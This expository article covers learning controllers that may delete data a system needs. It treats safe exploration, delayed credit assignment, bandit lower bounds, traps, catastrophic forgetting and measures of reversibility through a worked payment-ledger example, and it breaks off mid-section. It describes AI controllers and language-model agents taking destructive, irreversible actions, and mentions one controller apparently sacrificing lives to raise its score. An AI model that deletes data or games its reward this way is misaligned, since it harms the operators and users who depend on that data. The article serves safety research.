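# Learning Controllers and Destructive Actions: Reward Range, Action Limits and the Deletion of Needed Data

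## What a learning controller is and how it could delete data the system needs

A learning controller is a program that chooses actions on another computer system and changes its choices according to the rewards it receives. The other system, called the managed system, includes the computers, software and data on which the controller acts, and may be anything from a single database to a data centre with thousands of servers. The controller learns by reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program tries actions, receives a number as a reward after each one, and gradually comes to favour the actions that bring high numbers. The method is attractive because nobody has to tell the controller the right action in advance. However, a controller that learns what its actions do by trying them may try deleting a file that the system cannot run without.

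Such controllers are in demand because modern computer systems are so large. Operators must decide how many copies of a service to run, which machines to run them on and how much memory each may use, and they must revise these decisions whenever the load changes. They mostly leave this to hand-tuned rules. Kubernetes, the most widely deployed program for running services across many machines, by default compares one measurement, such as processor use, with a threshold to decide when to add or remove capacity. *VERA* (2026), a design for a controller that learns how much memory to give large computing jobs, argues that threshold rules react late, need an expert to tune them for each application and adapt poorly when the workload changes.

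It is unsettled whether learning does better. In *Incentives and Evidence in Learned Service Orchestration*, Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026) point out that after more than a decade of research, operators still do not use reinforcement learning for this work at scale. They re-evaluated three influential learned systems, including an autoscaler (a program that adjusts capacity to load). When measurements arrived ten seconds late, the autoscaler beat the simple threshold rule supplied with its simulator by 965 cost units, but its lead over a controller built to behave like the one in Kubernetes was only 23. Because learning controllers are not used at scale, accidents with them are mostly hypothetical for now. However, language-model agents, which carry out tasks by running commands and using tools, have already deleted real data.

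### States, actions and rewards

The state is everything about the managed system at a given moment that affects what happens next. A controller rarely has access to all of it and has to infer it from measurements. For a service that runs language models, *Cloud-native and Distributed Systems for Efficient and Scalable Large Language Models* (2026) lists measurements such as queue length, response times and how busy the accelerator chips are. A controller can't tell from queue length whether next month's accounts depend on a certain file.

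An action is an operation that the controller orders. *Safe-Operation-Constrained Reinforcement-Learning-Based Application Manager* (Nag, Burk and colleagues, 2020), a patent application from the software company VMware, describes an action as a list of numbers that encodes a command with its arguments. The command may be anything that an operating system or a management server can execute, which could include deleting data. Khilji and colleagues distinguish the immediate effect of each command, which the interface specifies before any data come in, from the further effects, which spread through queues and users' behaviour and which a controller can learn only from data. The interface therefore specifies that a delete command removes files, but the controller can only learn from data whether the rest of the system needs them.

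The reward is a single number that the controller receives after each action. The designer decides what the reward depends on, and the controller cannot change this. A policy is the rule the controller uses to pick an action in a given state. It may assign probabilities to several actions instead of specifying one.

What the controller learns to make large is the return, the sum of future rewards with later ones counted for less:

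G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

Here r₁ is the reward for the present action, r₂ the reward for the next one, and so on. The discount factor γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward's weight once for each step of delay. If γ is 0.99 and a step lasts an hour, a reward that comes a day later counts for about 79 per cent of its full value. Discounting also keeps the sum finite when the controller runs with no end date. With the same γ, a reward of 1 every hour adds up to 1/(1 − 0.99), or 100.

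The action value, written Q(s, a), is the average return when the controller takes action a in state s and follows its policy afterwards. The controller does not know these values at the start, so it works with estimates. In the design that Nag and colleagues describe, the controller updates its estimate for an action after taking it, moving the estimate part of the way towards the reward it received plus the discounted estimate for its next action. For an action it has never taken, the controller has only its initial estimate or one extrapolated from other cases.

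### Exploration

A controller that always takes the action with the highest estimate will never discover that one of its low estimates is wrong. Nag and colleagues illustrate this with a landscape of two hills, where height represents value. A controller that only climbs ends up on the lower hill, because every route to the higher one first crosses lower ground. Learning controllers therefore explore, which means they take an action to find out what it does even though another looks better.

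The simplest method is the epsilon-greedy rule. The controller picks an action at random from the whole list with a small probability ε (epsilon), and otherwise takes the action with the highest estimate. Nag and colleagues suggest setting ε to 0.1 or 0.01. The rule is decades old and still in use. *SAIR* (2026) is an autoscaler for machine-learning pipelines in which a language model normally picks the actions. It makes a random probe with probability ε in each round, and ε decays over successive rounds.

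A controller draws actions at random because testing every action in every state beforehand may be practical only for small problems. With 1,000 actions and 10,000 states there are ten million combinations, and Nag and colleagues estimate that trying each one once would take many months. If the right choice also depends on the previous state, the count rises to 10¹¹ and the time to thousands of years. The controller therefore has to sample a small part of this space and guess at the rest. Its designer has to do the same, and so cannot confirm that every combination is harmless before the random draws begin.

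Designers try to keep most of the learning off live systems. In the procedure that Nag and colleagues set out, the controller trains first on a simulator built from the behaviour of a real installation, and then on a live system, before it starts managing the system it is meant for. It may keep adjusting its policy there, since the software, the machines and the load all change. *Cloud-native and Distributed Systems for Efficient and Scalable Large Language Models* describes offline training, limits on control and human oversight as still important at this stage, because measurements arrive late, new capacity needs time to warm up, and conditions can shift faster than the controller reacts.

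How much harm a random action can do depends on the task. Khilji and colleagues grade common tasks by how easily an action can be reversed and how much harm a wrong one does. Spreading requests among servers is easy to reverse and low risk, while moving services between machines is hard to reverse and high risk. They find that the most credible results for reinforcement learning come from load balancing and simple scaling, where ordinary rules already do well. An operator can also undo much of the harm from a bad experiment in these tasks, so success there is weak evidence about a controller that can delete data.

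### One action, two outcomes

Nag and colleagues illustrate the problem with a plot that has states on one axis, actions on the other, and a dot whose height shows the reward for each combination. Many combinations have no dot, since not all of them need be possible, and many of the dots lie at zero. Action 8 earns a very large reward in state 2 but a very large negative reward in state 7, which may indicate serious harm to the managed system, "perhaps even causing data loss or a system crash". They write that it would be foolish to build a controller that could try the second combination while exploring, but equally foolish to remove action 8 altogether, since managing the system well may depend on it.

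The states and actions in the drawing are invented, but deletion is a natural example. A server that can never delete anything eventually fills up and stops, and a server that deletes the wrong thing may stop as well. Neither blind trial nor a total ban works, so the controller needs some way to tell safe deletions from harmful ones before it acts. VMware's patent *Safe-operation-constrained reinforcement-learning-based application manager* (Nag, Burk and colleagues, 2021), granted in June 2021, proposes a set of filters that check each action on its way to the managed system. A later VMware patent application, *Methods and Systems That Safely Implement Control Policies …* (Vilcu, Rudy and colleagues, 2024), goes further and stops controllers from exploring at all once they run a live target system.

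This general problem is called safe exploration. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) lists it as one of five research problems about accidents in machine learning. The aim is to keep exploratory actions from doing more harm than the learner gains by exploring, especially irreversible harm. The paper notes that epsilon-greedy exploration picks actions at random and so makes no attempt to avoid dangerous ones. A bad choice in a video game loses some points, but in the real world it may destroy the learner or leave it in a trap state, where no later choice leads back to good rewards. According to the paper, a little prior knowledge is often enough to avoid the danger. For example, someone who wants to learn about tigers needs to know very little about them to see that buying a book is safer than buying a tiger.

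Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues had already used the term for industrial plants in *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (2008), and they too judged epsilon-greedy exploration unsafe. They call a transition from one state to the next fatal if its reward falls below a chosen threshold, and they call a state supercritical if no policy starting from it can guarantee that a fatal transition will never follow. In their simulated gas turbine, more fuel brings more power and more reward, but above half fuel a hum in the combustion chamber builds up from step to step, and a heavy hum damages the turbine. The controller can lower the fuel by only a twentieth of its full range per step, so if it reacts too late, the hum keeps growing while the fuel comes down. Many states of this turbine look safe by their current reward but lead to a fatal transition whatever the controller does.

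The same can happen with lost data. A system that has lost a file may run normally, and keep receiving normal rewards, until a program tries to read the file. The drawing by Nag and colleagues makes the problem look a little easier than it is, because it shows the bad reward arriving together with the bad action.

### The ledger example

*The First Law of Robotics* (Weld and Etzioni, 1994) describes an imaginary software robot ordered to bring disk use below 90 per cent. It succeeded by deleting irreplaceable documents that it had not backed up to tape. The robot planned its actions but did not learn. Weld and Etzioni assumed that it had complete and correct information about its starting point and could predict the effect of every action, so it destroyed the documents because its orders did not account for them. A learning controller can do the same damage without any such information, while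 finding out what its actions do.

In a simple example, a learning controller manages a company's payment service and takes one of ten actions each hour. An hour of ordinary service earns a reward of 1. The designer also wants free disk space, so deleting a directory earns an extra 1 in the same hour. Nine of the actions are routine, such as restarting a process or moving load between machines, and delete nothing. The tenth deletes a directory that the designer thought held old output but that actually holds the only copy of the payment ledger, the record of who has paid and who owes.

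The service next needs the ledger 720 hours (thirty days) after the deletion. Until then it works normally, and the controller receives a reward of 1 each hour. At hour 720 the service fails permanently because nobody can restore the ledger, and every reward from then on is 0, whatever the controller does. The discount factor is 0.99 per hour. If the failure counts as fatal, the system is supercritical, as Hans and colleagues define the term, from the moment of the deletion, even though rewards stay normal for thirty days. The tenth action is not bad in itself, since the same command would have freed some disk space and harmed nobody if the company had first moved the ledger elsewhere.

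The controller starts with none of this information. It has only the hourly reward, which is highest, at 2, in the hour of the deletion.

The reward range is the interval between the lowest and highest rewards a controller can receive in one step. In the example, it runs from 0, for an hour with the service down, to 2, for an hour of service with a deletion. The return, unlike the range, covers more than a single step, and comes to 100 for a service that runs forever with no deletion. The range includes no negative values because the designer set no penalty (a negative reward for an unwanted outcome) for losing the ledger. As far as the designer knew, the directory held nothing that anyone would miss.

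## Why trial and error leads to the deletion, and why one deletion does not teach the lesson

Suppose the controller in the ledger example explores by the epsilon-greedy rule with ε set to 0.1, so it picks an action at random 10 per cent of the time. On average, one in ten of those random picks is the deletion, so the chance that it deletes the ledger is at least 1 per cent an hour. The chance is higher if the deletion has the highest estimate.

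The probability that the ledger survives n hours is at most 0.99ⁿ. This is about 0.18 for a week (168 hours), so the controller has at least about an 82 per cent chance of deleting the ledger in that time. By the 69th hour, it is more likely than not to have done so. No penalty, however large, lowers these chances, because a penalty changes the controller's estimates, and the controller does not use them when it picks an action at random.

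If an operator restored the directory within the hour each time, and exploration never stopped, the controller would delete it about 88 times a year. With ε at 0.01, the chance of a deletion in the first week falls to about 15 per cent, and the yearly number of deletions falls to about nine. Letting ε shrink helps more. If ε starts at 0.1 and halves every day, the chance that a random pick ever hits the ledger is only about 30 per cent. However, within a couple of weeks the controller almost stops testing its other estimates, including any that are wrong. It may also eventually delete the ledger without a random pick.

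### The reward comes at once and the failure 720 hours later

After a long period of routine work, the controller's estimates for the nine routine actions are near 100, the return for a service that runs forever. Then it picks an action at random and deletes the ledger. It receives a reward of 2, and because its measurements look the same as before, its estimate of future return doesn't change. The update rule that Nag and colleagues describe therefore moves the estimate for the deletion towards 2 + 0.99 × 100, or 101, while routine work moves an estimate only towards 1 + 0.99 × 100, or 100.

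The controller first learns that the deletion scores higher than every other action on the list. If the directory came back each time and nobody had set a penalty, the estimate for deleting it would rise above the others. The controller would then delete it in 91 hours out of 100, 90 times because deletion had the highest estimate and once by a random pick. The figure of 88 deletions a year is therefore a minimum.

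If nobody restores the ledger, the service fails at hour 720. Suppose the controller restarted a process in the hour before. If its estimates for a dead service start at 0, the update lowers the estimate for restarting a process from 100 towards 1, although the restart was harmless. The estimate for the deletion stays high.

Researchers trace the credit-assignment problem, the difficulty of connecting an outcome with the earlier actions that caused it, to a 1961 paper by the computer scientist Marvin Minsky. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two reasons why an outcome may come late. Sometimes an action leads to a reward only if the right actions follow it, as when a player has to pick up a key and later open a door with it. In other cases the outcome takes a long time to appear, and nothing the learner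 does in between makes much difference. The ledger case is of the second kind, since the controller has to disregard 719 irrelevant actions to find the one that mattered.

Pignatelli and colleagues explain that most methods instead credit the actions just before an outcome, even when only a much earlier action caused it, because they use closeness in time as a rough guide to responsibility. Some methods pass part of the credit further back, with a weight that shrinks at every step. If each step multiplies the weight by 0.9, a common setting, the deletion's share of the blame after 719 steps is about 10⁻³³.

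*RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) proved that when methods update one estimate from the next, the number of updates they need grows exponentially with the delay before the reward. The alternative is to wait until the end of each run and credit every action with the whole return. This avoids the chain of updates but mixes the effect of each action with random variation from all the others, so the learner has to average over many runs. In one of the paper's test tasks, the best first two moves lost 50 points at once and gained 150 points at the end, 18 steps later. Any other opening gained 50 points at once and nothing afterwards. As the delay grew, the standard methods took far longer to find the better opening.

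RUDDER trains a second network to predict the final return from the whole sequence of events, and moves the reward to the steps at which the prediction changes. It learned these tasks much faster than the standard methods, and it learned faster than its baseline in 32 of 52 Atari video games. However, the second network learns from completed runs, so to learn that deletions come before failures, it would need a collection of runs in which the service had failed. Arjona-Medina and colleagues also report trouble with very long sequences, and in the Atari experiments they cut the sequences into pieces of 500 frames, which are too short to contain a delay of 720 steps.

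The discount factor adds a separate problem. At γ = 0.99, a loss that begins 720 hours from now counts for about 0.0007 of its full value. The whole future of the service is worth 100, so at the time of the deletion, losing it counts for only 0.07, less than the extra reward of 1 for the disk space. Even a controller that predicted the outcome exactly would delete the ledger. That fault is in the numbers the designer chose. With γ at 0.999, the future is worth 1,000 and losing it counts for about 487, so the deletion is a serious mistake by the controller's own measure. But a controller that learns by trial gets evidence of this only 720 hours after the deletion, when the service has already failed for good.

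### Optimism about untried actions

Epsilon-greedy exploration reaches the deletion by chance. Other methods steer the controller toward untried actions, including the deletion, because they treat every action as good until the controller has tried it. The best-known example is *R-max* (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 2002).

An R-max controller keeps a complete model of the managed system, covering the reward for every action in every state and where each action leads. In the initial model, every action earns the largest possible reward, Rmax, and leads to an imaginary state in which every later action also earns Rmax. The controller works out the best plan under this model and follows it. When it tries an action for the first time, it replaces Rmax with the real reward. It replaces the imaginary destination only after a set number of trials, which grows with Rmax. It then plans again. Each plan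 either earns nearly the best achievable reward or leads to something unfamiliar, from which the controller learns.

In the ledger example, Rmax is 2. Once the controller has tried the nine routine actions, it has recorded a reward of 1 for each, while its model still predicts a reward of 2 for the deletion. The controller therefore deletes the ledger at the next opportunity. The real reward for that hour is 2, as predicted, and in the model the deletion still leads to the imaginary state, so the controller would delete the ledger again if someone restored it.

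Brafman and Tennenholtz proved that R-max reaches nearly the best average reward in a number of steps that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. They define the best average reward as the best achievable from the worst starting state. In the ledger example, that state is a dead service, where the best achievable reward is 0, so R-max still meets its guarantee after destroying the ledger. They note that a learner without prior knowledge can't tell which action is right until it has tried the alternatives, even if one of those leads somewhere very bad. They consider their result interesting mainly where every state is reachable from every other.

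### Why good rules keep trying bad actions

A theorem from statistics limits how far a cleverer method could improve on these by trying each bad action once and then leaving it alone. Lai and Robbins (1985), in *Asymptotically Efficient Adaptive Allocation Rules*, studied the multi-armed bandit, a simplified learning problem named after slot machines. The learner picks one of several arms in each round and receives a random reward, whose distribution depends only on the arm. There are no states, so no pull affects the rewards available from later pulls. Regret is the total reward the learner loses, on average, compared with always pulling the best arm.

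Lai and Robbins proved that, for a rule that performs well on every problem in its class, the average number of pulls of each inferior arm in n rounds is, for large n, at least about

(log n) / I

Here log is the natural logarithm, and I is the Kullback–Leibler number, which measures how much evidence an average pull of the inferior arm gives that its rewards are distributed differently from the best arm's. The easier the two distributions are to tell apart, the larger I is and the fewer pulls the rule needs. But log n grows without limit, so no fixed number of pulls of the inferior arm is enough.

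The theorem requires the rewards of each arm to come from a known family of distributions. The quantity I must be finite and above zero whenever the learner compares a distribution with a better one, and it must change smoothly as the better one varies. For any distribution in the family, there must be another with a slightly higher average. Most importantly, the rule's regret must grow more slowly than any power of n on every problem in the class, not just the one it faces.

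The proof relies on this last condition. It compares two problems that are identical except for arm 3, which is bad in the first and slightly better than all the others in the second. A rule can tell the two apart only by pulling arm 3. If it pulls arm 3 too rarely in the first problem, it will, with some probability, also neglect it in the second and lose a great deal there. To do well in both, the rule has to keep checking arm 3.

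Suppose the rewards are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the bad arm's average reward is 1 lower than the best arm's. I is then one half, and the formula gives about 18 pulls of the bad arm in a year of hourly rounds and about 23 in ten years. These figures are rough because the bound is exact only in the limit. The epsilon-greedy controller makes far more deletions, 88 a year, but even the best rule of this kind does not stop deleting.

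A bandit problem is a poor model of losing a ledger, because a slot machine still works after a bad pull. Ren and Zhang (2024), in *On Lai's Upper Confidence Bound in Multi-Armed Bandits*, list later extensions of the bound to other reward distributions and to problems with states. The upper confidence bound rule keeps trying a bad action for a reason that also applies to deletion: the results so far have not ruled out that the action is the best one.

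Outside knowledge can remove the reason to try the deletion. *Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger* (2026) restates the bound for more general classes of problems and allows the information number to be infinite. It is infinite when the class contains no problem in which the action is best, and the required number of trials is then zero. If the designer can rule out in advance every case in which deleting the ledger is the best action, the theorem does not require the controller to delete it even once.

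### Agents that must do well in every environment

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) drops the assumption that mistakes are reversible. The learner acts in an environment that has no restarts and may have traps. It can't rule out any environment whose probabilities a computer program could calculate. Rewards lie between 0 and 1.

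A learner is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every such environment, the value of its policy eventually approaches the best value achievable from its current situation. This standard is lenient enough that a controller whose service has permanently failed meets it automatically, because no other policy would earn more than 0. Standards based on regret are stricter because they compare the learner with what it could have earned from the beginning.

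By the theorem, for any event, with probability 1, either the event happens or the learner eventually loses all access to it. Losing access means that no recognisable opportunity keeps recurring in which some course of action would cause the event with at least a fixed probability. If the event is the learner's own destruction, the learner ends up either destroyed or "incapacitated". If the event is the loss of the ledger, the controller ends up either deleting the ledger or unable to delete it.

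The theorem's one assumption about the true environment is that no course of action brings nearly the maximum reward forever. Cohen and colleagues call this assumption "No Heaven". The ledger example satisfies it because an hour of routine service earns only half the maximum and there is just one directory to delete.

The proof resembles Lai and Robbins's but goes further. Suppose the learner tries some course of action only a limited number of times, though the occasion for it keeps returning. Some possible environment matches the true one in everything the learner has experienced, but in it one more try would bring maximum reward forever. The learner can't rule out that environment and has to do well in it too, so it has to try again. The same argument applies after every try, so the learner tries every course of action infinitely often, including those with some fixed chance of causing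 the disaster. If that chance is 1 per cent, the probability of avoiding the disaster in m separate tries is at most 0.99ᵐ, which approaches zero as m grows.

One researcher recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tried it, though it bothered him that he might be missing out. An asymptotically optimal learner would have to jump to find out whether it could fly.

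The theorem does not cover every learner. The epsilon-greedy rule is not asymptotically optimal in such a wide range of environments, even if ε shrinks slowly, because it can miss effects that appear only at rare moments. (With a constant ε it still deletes the ledger, for the simpler reason given above.) A learner that weighs possible environments by their probability may also stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues give an example in which a safe action gives a reward of 0.5 and a second action might give a reward of 1 from some unknown time onwards. At the start, the second action is worth trying because its expected value is about 0.59. After it has failed at step 100, trying it again is worth at most about 0.46, so the learner stays with the safe action. Cohen and colleagues consider this reasonable, although the learner may miss a better reward.

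The theorem also gives no timetable, so on its own it does not predict that a particular controller will delete anything this year. And for a database controller, the second of its two outcomes can be acceptable. If an administrator withdraws the controller's permission to delete the ledger, the controller loses access to that event but can still do the rest of its job. Cohen and colleagues similarly say that a chess program is not incapacitated just because it can't destroy itself.

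### From one directory to another

One deletion is enough to teach a controller not to delete the same directory again if the controller keeps its estimates in a table, receives a large penalty in the same hour and never explores again. But the table has a separate entry for each state and action, so a penalty for deleting the ledger does not change the estimate for deleting the customer list. If fifty directories on a server hold data that the company needs, the controller must delete all fifty to learn not to delete them.

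A neural network can generalise because it estimates the value of a new case from its resemblance to old ones, but resemblance may be a poor guide. A directory of old output and a directory with the only copy of the ledger may have similar names, sizes and dates, but differ in whether another program will later need the contents. After one bad deletion, a network might avoid all deletions, including those that keep the disk from filling up, or it might avoid only directories very similar to the one it deleted.

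*Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning* (2019) tested learners in new environments with the same basic rules as their training environments, and counted any dangerous behaviour as a catastrophe. A standard deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates action values, still caused catastrophes after training in 1,000 environments. Few companies would let a controller train on that many servers if it might damage them. Combining several networks, or adding a classifier for dangerous actions, significantly reduced the number of catastrophes.

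More recently, *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (2026) poses this question for language-model agents that learn by imitating a safe teacher on some tasks and then face new ones. These agents can learn without causing damage, but they still have to apply what they learned to new cases.

### How neural networks forget disasters

Even for the same directory, what the controller learns from a deletion may not last. If the controller keeps its estimates in a table, an entry changes only when it takes that action again. In a neural network, all the estimates depend on the same weights, so training on routine hours can also change the estimate for a deletion that happened months ago. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting.

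*Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016) shows how a deep Q-network can forget the disasters it has learned to avoid. The network trains on samples from a store of past experience. As the controller gets better at avoiding disasters, fewer of them enter the store, and the old ones eventually drop out. Keeping all past experience doesn't solve the problem, because disasters then become a vanishing share of the samples. In either case, nothing keeps the network's value estimates for disasters low, so they may drift upwards until the controller causes another disaster and the cycle repeats.

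*Adventure Seeker*, a very simple game, was invented to show that a network can learn to avoid a disaster and later cause it again. A player stands on a hill and steps left or right, with a little random noise. The reward increases further up the hill, to the right, but a player who goes too far falls off the edge and the game ends. The network quickly learned the sensible strategy of climbing to a certain point and hovering there. With further training, however, it came to move right every time and fell off. In *Cart-Pole*, a standard exercise in balancing a pole on a cart, the network also kept failing, eventually at a constant rate.

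The remedy was a second network, the fear model, which estimates the probability that a state will lead to a catastrophe within a set number of steps, called the fear radius. When a catastrophe happens, the states within that radius go into a permanent store of dangerous examples, and the states before them go into a store of safe examples. The fear model trains on equal numbers from each, so dangerous examples always remain part of its training. The controller's update subtracts the estimated probability, multiplied by a constant, from the value the main network is learning, which in effect adds a learned penalty for getting close to a catastrophe.

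In *Adventure Seeker*, every controller with a fear model stopped falling off within 14 games. Results were mixed on Atari games, where each lost life counted as a catastrophe. In *Asteroids*, the fear model led to higher scores and fewer catastrophes. In *Freeway*, the controller with a fear model learned to play, while the plain network scored nothing. In *Seaquest*, scores rose but the catastrophe rate stayed about the same. Lipton and colleagues suspect that the controller had learned to score more by sacrificing lives.

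The fear model has to learn from catastrophes that have already happened, so it can keep a controller from repeating a disaster but can't help it avoid the first one. The method also counts only the steps shortly before a disaster as dangerous. The fear radius was 5 steps in most of the experiments and 20 in *Cart-Pole*, where 5 steps gave too little warning. With a radius of 20 in the ledger example, the method would label the last 20 hours before the failure as dangerous and the hour of the deletion, 720 hours before the failure, as safe.

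In *Trial without Error* (2017), Saunders, Sastry and colleagues found the same kind of forgetting under a very large penalty. Their controller played the video game *Pong*, and they counted moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen as a catastrophe. The controller never stopped causing catastrophes, even though the penalty was larger than any total reward it could earn in a game.

To find out why, they counted how often a version of the controller attempted catastrophic moves while a safeguard blocked them. With both learning and random choices left on, it made about 0.012 attempts per game. The rate rose to 0.079 when they removed only the randomness, and fell to 0.003 when they switched off only learning. With both off, it fell to zero. This points to forgetting as the main cause and random choices as a minor one. Even after the controller had mastered the game, the probability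 it gave to a catastrophic move kept varying between one in a billion and 0.3.

Later work has reduced the problem but not removed it. Lipton and colleagues had shown the main network its past catastrophes more often and seen no improvement. *Look Before You Leap* (2021), by contrast, reports that storing unsafe examples separately and sampling them more heavily is effective against forgetting. The two used different learners, so the results need not conflict. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (2026) compared methods in environments that change over time. It found that current safe learning methods still tended to forget heavily, and that methods designed to prevent forgetting but without safety measures often broke the safety limits. In one test, a method that combined both kinds of protection had the fewest violations and the second-least forgetting,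 but earned a lower reward.

Another approach is to keep the record outside the network. *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (2022) describes a database of state-action pairs that have proved catastrophic. The designer checks every new policy against the database, which several controllers can share, so that no recorded pair is repeated. A pair that nobody foresaw is added only after some controller has taken that action in that state.

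## Destructive, irreversible and merely costly actions

In the ledger example, the deletion is destructive, irreversible and catastrophic, but these are separate properties. An action is destructive if it removes or corrupts something the managed system or its users need. It is irreversible if nobody can restore the earlier state by any means available, and catastrophic if no later gain can make up for the loss it causes. An action is merely costly if later gains can make up for the loss, as when a controller restarts a server halfway through a long calculation.

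People often confuse destructive, irreversible and catastrophic actions. *Rollback Mechanisms for Cloud Management APIs Using AI Planning* calls deleting a virtual disk with important data a catastrophic mistake, but proposes a rollback method to make such mistakes less severe. If the rollback restores the disk in time, the deletion was destructive but neither irreversible nor catastrophic.

The three properties can occur in any combination:

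| Action | Destructive | Irreversible | Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving load from one server to another | no | no | no |
| Deleting a settings file that has a tested backup | yes | no | no |
| Clearing an expired cache | no | yes | no |
| Deleting the only copy of error logs that an engineer needs this week | yes | yes | no |
| Renting so many extra servers that the bill bankrupts the company | no | no | yes |
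| Deleting the ledger when the restore takes longer than the company can survive | yes | no | yes |
| Publishing customers' medical records | no | yes | yes |
| Deleting the only copy of the ledger | yes | yes | yes |

An action is "irreversible" here if its effects on the managed system, including on the secrecy of its data, cannot be undone. The definition excludes the company's bank balance because otherwise spending money on servers would also count as irreversible.

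Deleting an expired cache is irreversible but harmless, because programs no longer use the temporary copies it holds. Some irreversible deletions are even required by law. European data protection law gives people the right, in certain circumstances, to have a company erase their personal data, and a company that could still restore the data would not have fully erased it. A controller that never took an irreversible action would cause the company to break this law, and it could still bankrupt the company by renting too many servers.

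### Reachability, ergodicity and traps

One state is reachable from another if some policy leads there. Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues (2021), in *There Is No Turning Back*, use this idea to define the degree of reversibility of an action. It is the highest probability, over all policies, of getting back to the earlier state s within k steps of taking action a:

φₖ(s, a) = max over policies π of P(back in s within k steps | action a in s, then π)

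Without the subscript, φ (phi) sets no limit on the number of steps. An action is reversible if φ is 1 and irreversible if φ is 0. When every action has only one possible outcome, φ is always 0 or 1. In the ledger example, none of the controller's ten actions restores a directory, so φ for the deletion is 0. If the company added an eleventh action that restored the directory from a copy, φ would be 1, even though the delete command would be the same.

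Taken literally, the definition makes almost everything irreversible, because a running computer's clock advances and its logs grow, so it never returns to exactly the same state. Slides on cloud management from NICTA (2013), an Australian research centre, point out that starting a virtual machine does not exactly reverse stopping it, since the machine may come back with a different network address. The slides add that restoring every property may not be necessary, so somebody has to decide which properties matter. *Supporting Undoability in Systems Operations* (Weber, Wada and colleagues, 2013) describes a tool that uses a model of what each cloud operation changes to report which operations an administrator could not undo and why. When an operation can be undone, a planning program works out the steps.

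An environment is ergodic if every state is reachable from every other, so no mistake in it is final. Cohen and colleagues criticize much of reinforcement learning for studying only ergodic environments, which excludes the danger of irreversible mistakes by assumption. In non-ergodic environments, the danger comes from trap states, where rewards never recover. Other irreversible changes can be harmless. For example, a system cannot return to its old state after clearing an expired cache, but rewards stay as good as before.

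Training in a simulator can hide traps because the simulator usually returns to its starting state after each episode, which restores the deleted ledger. If an episode lasts a week, it ends at least 552 hours before the service would have failed, so the controller learns only that the deletion earns an extra reward of 1. Longer episodes would let the failure happen, but the controller would lose only the rest of the episode, whereas a real company would lose the service permanently.

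### Exploring with a way back

Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, define safe exploration as exploration that keeps a way back. One of their examples is a robot helicopter that is learning to fly and cannot recover by itself after a crash. If they demanded a certain return, the helicopter could hardly ever take off, because there is always some small chance of an accident. They therefore let the user choose a safety level, δ (delta). An exploration policy is δ-safe if there is a return policy such that

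P(the system gets home | explore until time T, then follow the return policy) ≥ δ

Here T is the moment when someone calls off the exploration. The probability covers both chance events and the learner's uncertainty about how its environment works.

Because of this uncertainty, a controller may be unable to reliably undo an action even when a way to undo it exists. Suppose one of two keys opens a backup vault, and trying the wrong key destroys the contents. One of the keys would recover the data, but a controller that doesn't know which has only an even chance of choosing it.

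Averaging over the possibilities also gives wrong predictions. Suppose a restore command either always works or never works, with equal probability. A model that averages the two cases treats each attempt as an independent 50 per cent chance, and so predicts a 99.9 per cent chance of at least one success in ten attempts. The actual chance of at least one success is 50 per cent, however many times the controller tries.

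Moldovan and Abbeel also show that safety is a property of whole policies, not single actions. A controller with three copies of a database can delete one, rebuild it elsewhere and move on to the next without losing the data. If it deletes all three in a row, the data are gone. Both policies begin with the same deletion, so whether that deletion is safe depends on what the controller does next.

Deciding whether a δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore solve a stricter problem. Their program plans with an averaged model but subtracts a correction for uncertainty, so it never overstates the chance of return. It first computes the best policy for returning from each state, then the most informative exploration policy that keeps the corrected chance at δ or above. The resulting policy is safe but can be overcautious. In one small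 test, the program's estimate of the probability of failure was twice the real value.

The method was tested on a simulated rover that explored a 2-by-1-kilometre area of Mars for 15,000 steps. The rover could drive down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only 5 degrees, so a crater could trap it. Its learning was measured by how far its uncertainty about the terrain (its entropy) fell. Entropy fell by 35,975 at a safety level of 0.70, 12,660 at 0.90 and 7,680 at 0.98. Without a safety limit, the rover soon got stuck in a crater, and entropy fell by only 3,214. A rover with a limit of 0.98 and an uncorrected averaged model did just as badly.

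Raising the safety level from 0.70 to 0.98 thus reduced the information gathered by nearly four fifths, although even the most cautious rover gathered more than twice as much as the one without a limit. That advantage depends on the terrain, since a rover without a limit loses little where there are few traps. Even 0.98 is a low safety level when a company's only ledger is at risk. If fifty controllers each had an independent 98 per cent chance of exploring without losing its ledger, the chance that at least one would lose its ledger would be about 64 per cent.

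*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) also requires the way back to pass only through safe states. Both methods work only if the learner can judge a state before entering it. The rover had a satellite map and could measure the slopes around it before driving down them. A controller has no comparable way to foresee the effects of deleting a directory.

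### Estimating irreversibility from data

A learner without a model of the system can search its records for changes that only go one way. For example, most people can tell which came first if they see a photograph of an intact vase and another of the same vase broken. Rahaman, Wolf and colleagues (2019), in *Learning the Arrow of Time*, trained a neural network to use the same asymmetry.

An agent first takes random actions and records the states it passes through. The network then learns a function h that assigns a number to each state. Training makes the following quantity as large as possible, averaged over all recorded steps from a state s to the next state s′:

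average of [h(s′) − h(s)] − λ × average of [h(s′) − h(s)]²

The first term favours numbers that rise over time, and the second stops them from rising without limit. For two states considered on their own, if a fraction p of the recorded moves between them go forward, the best difference in h is (2p − 1)/(2λ). This difference is zero when the moves go both ways equally often (p = 1/2), and reaches its largest value, 1/(2λ), when they only go forward (p = 1).

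The rise in h over a step, written η (eta), therefore measures how one-way the step is. Rahaman and colleagues subtract it from the reward r:

new reward = r − β × max(η, 0)

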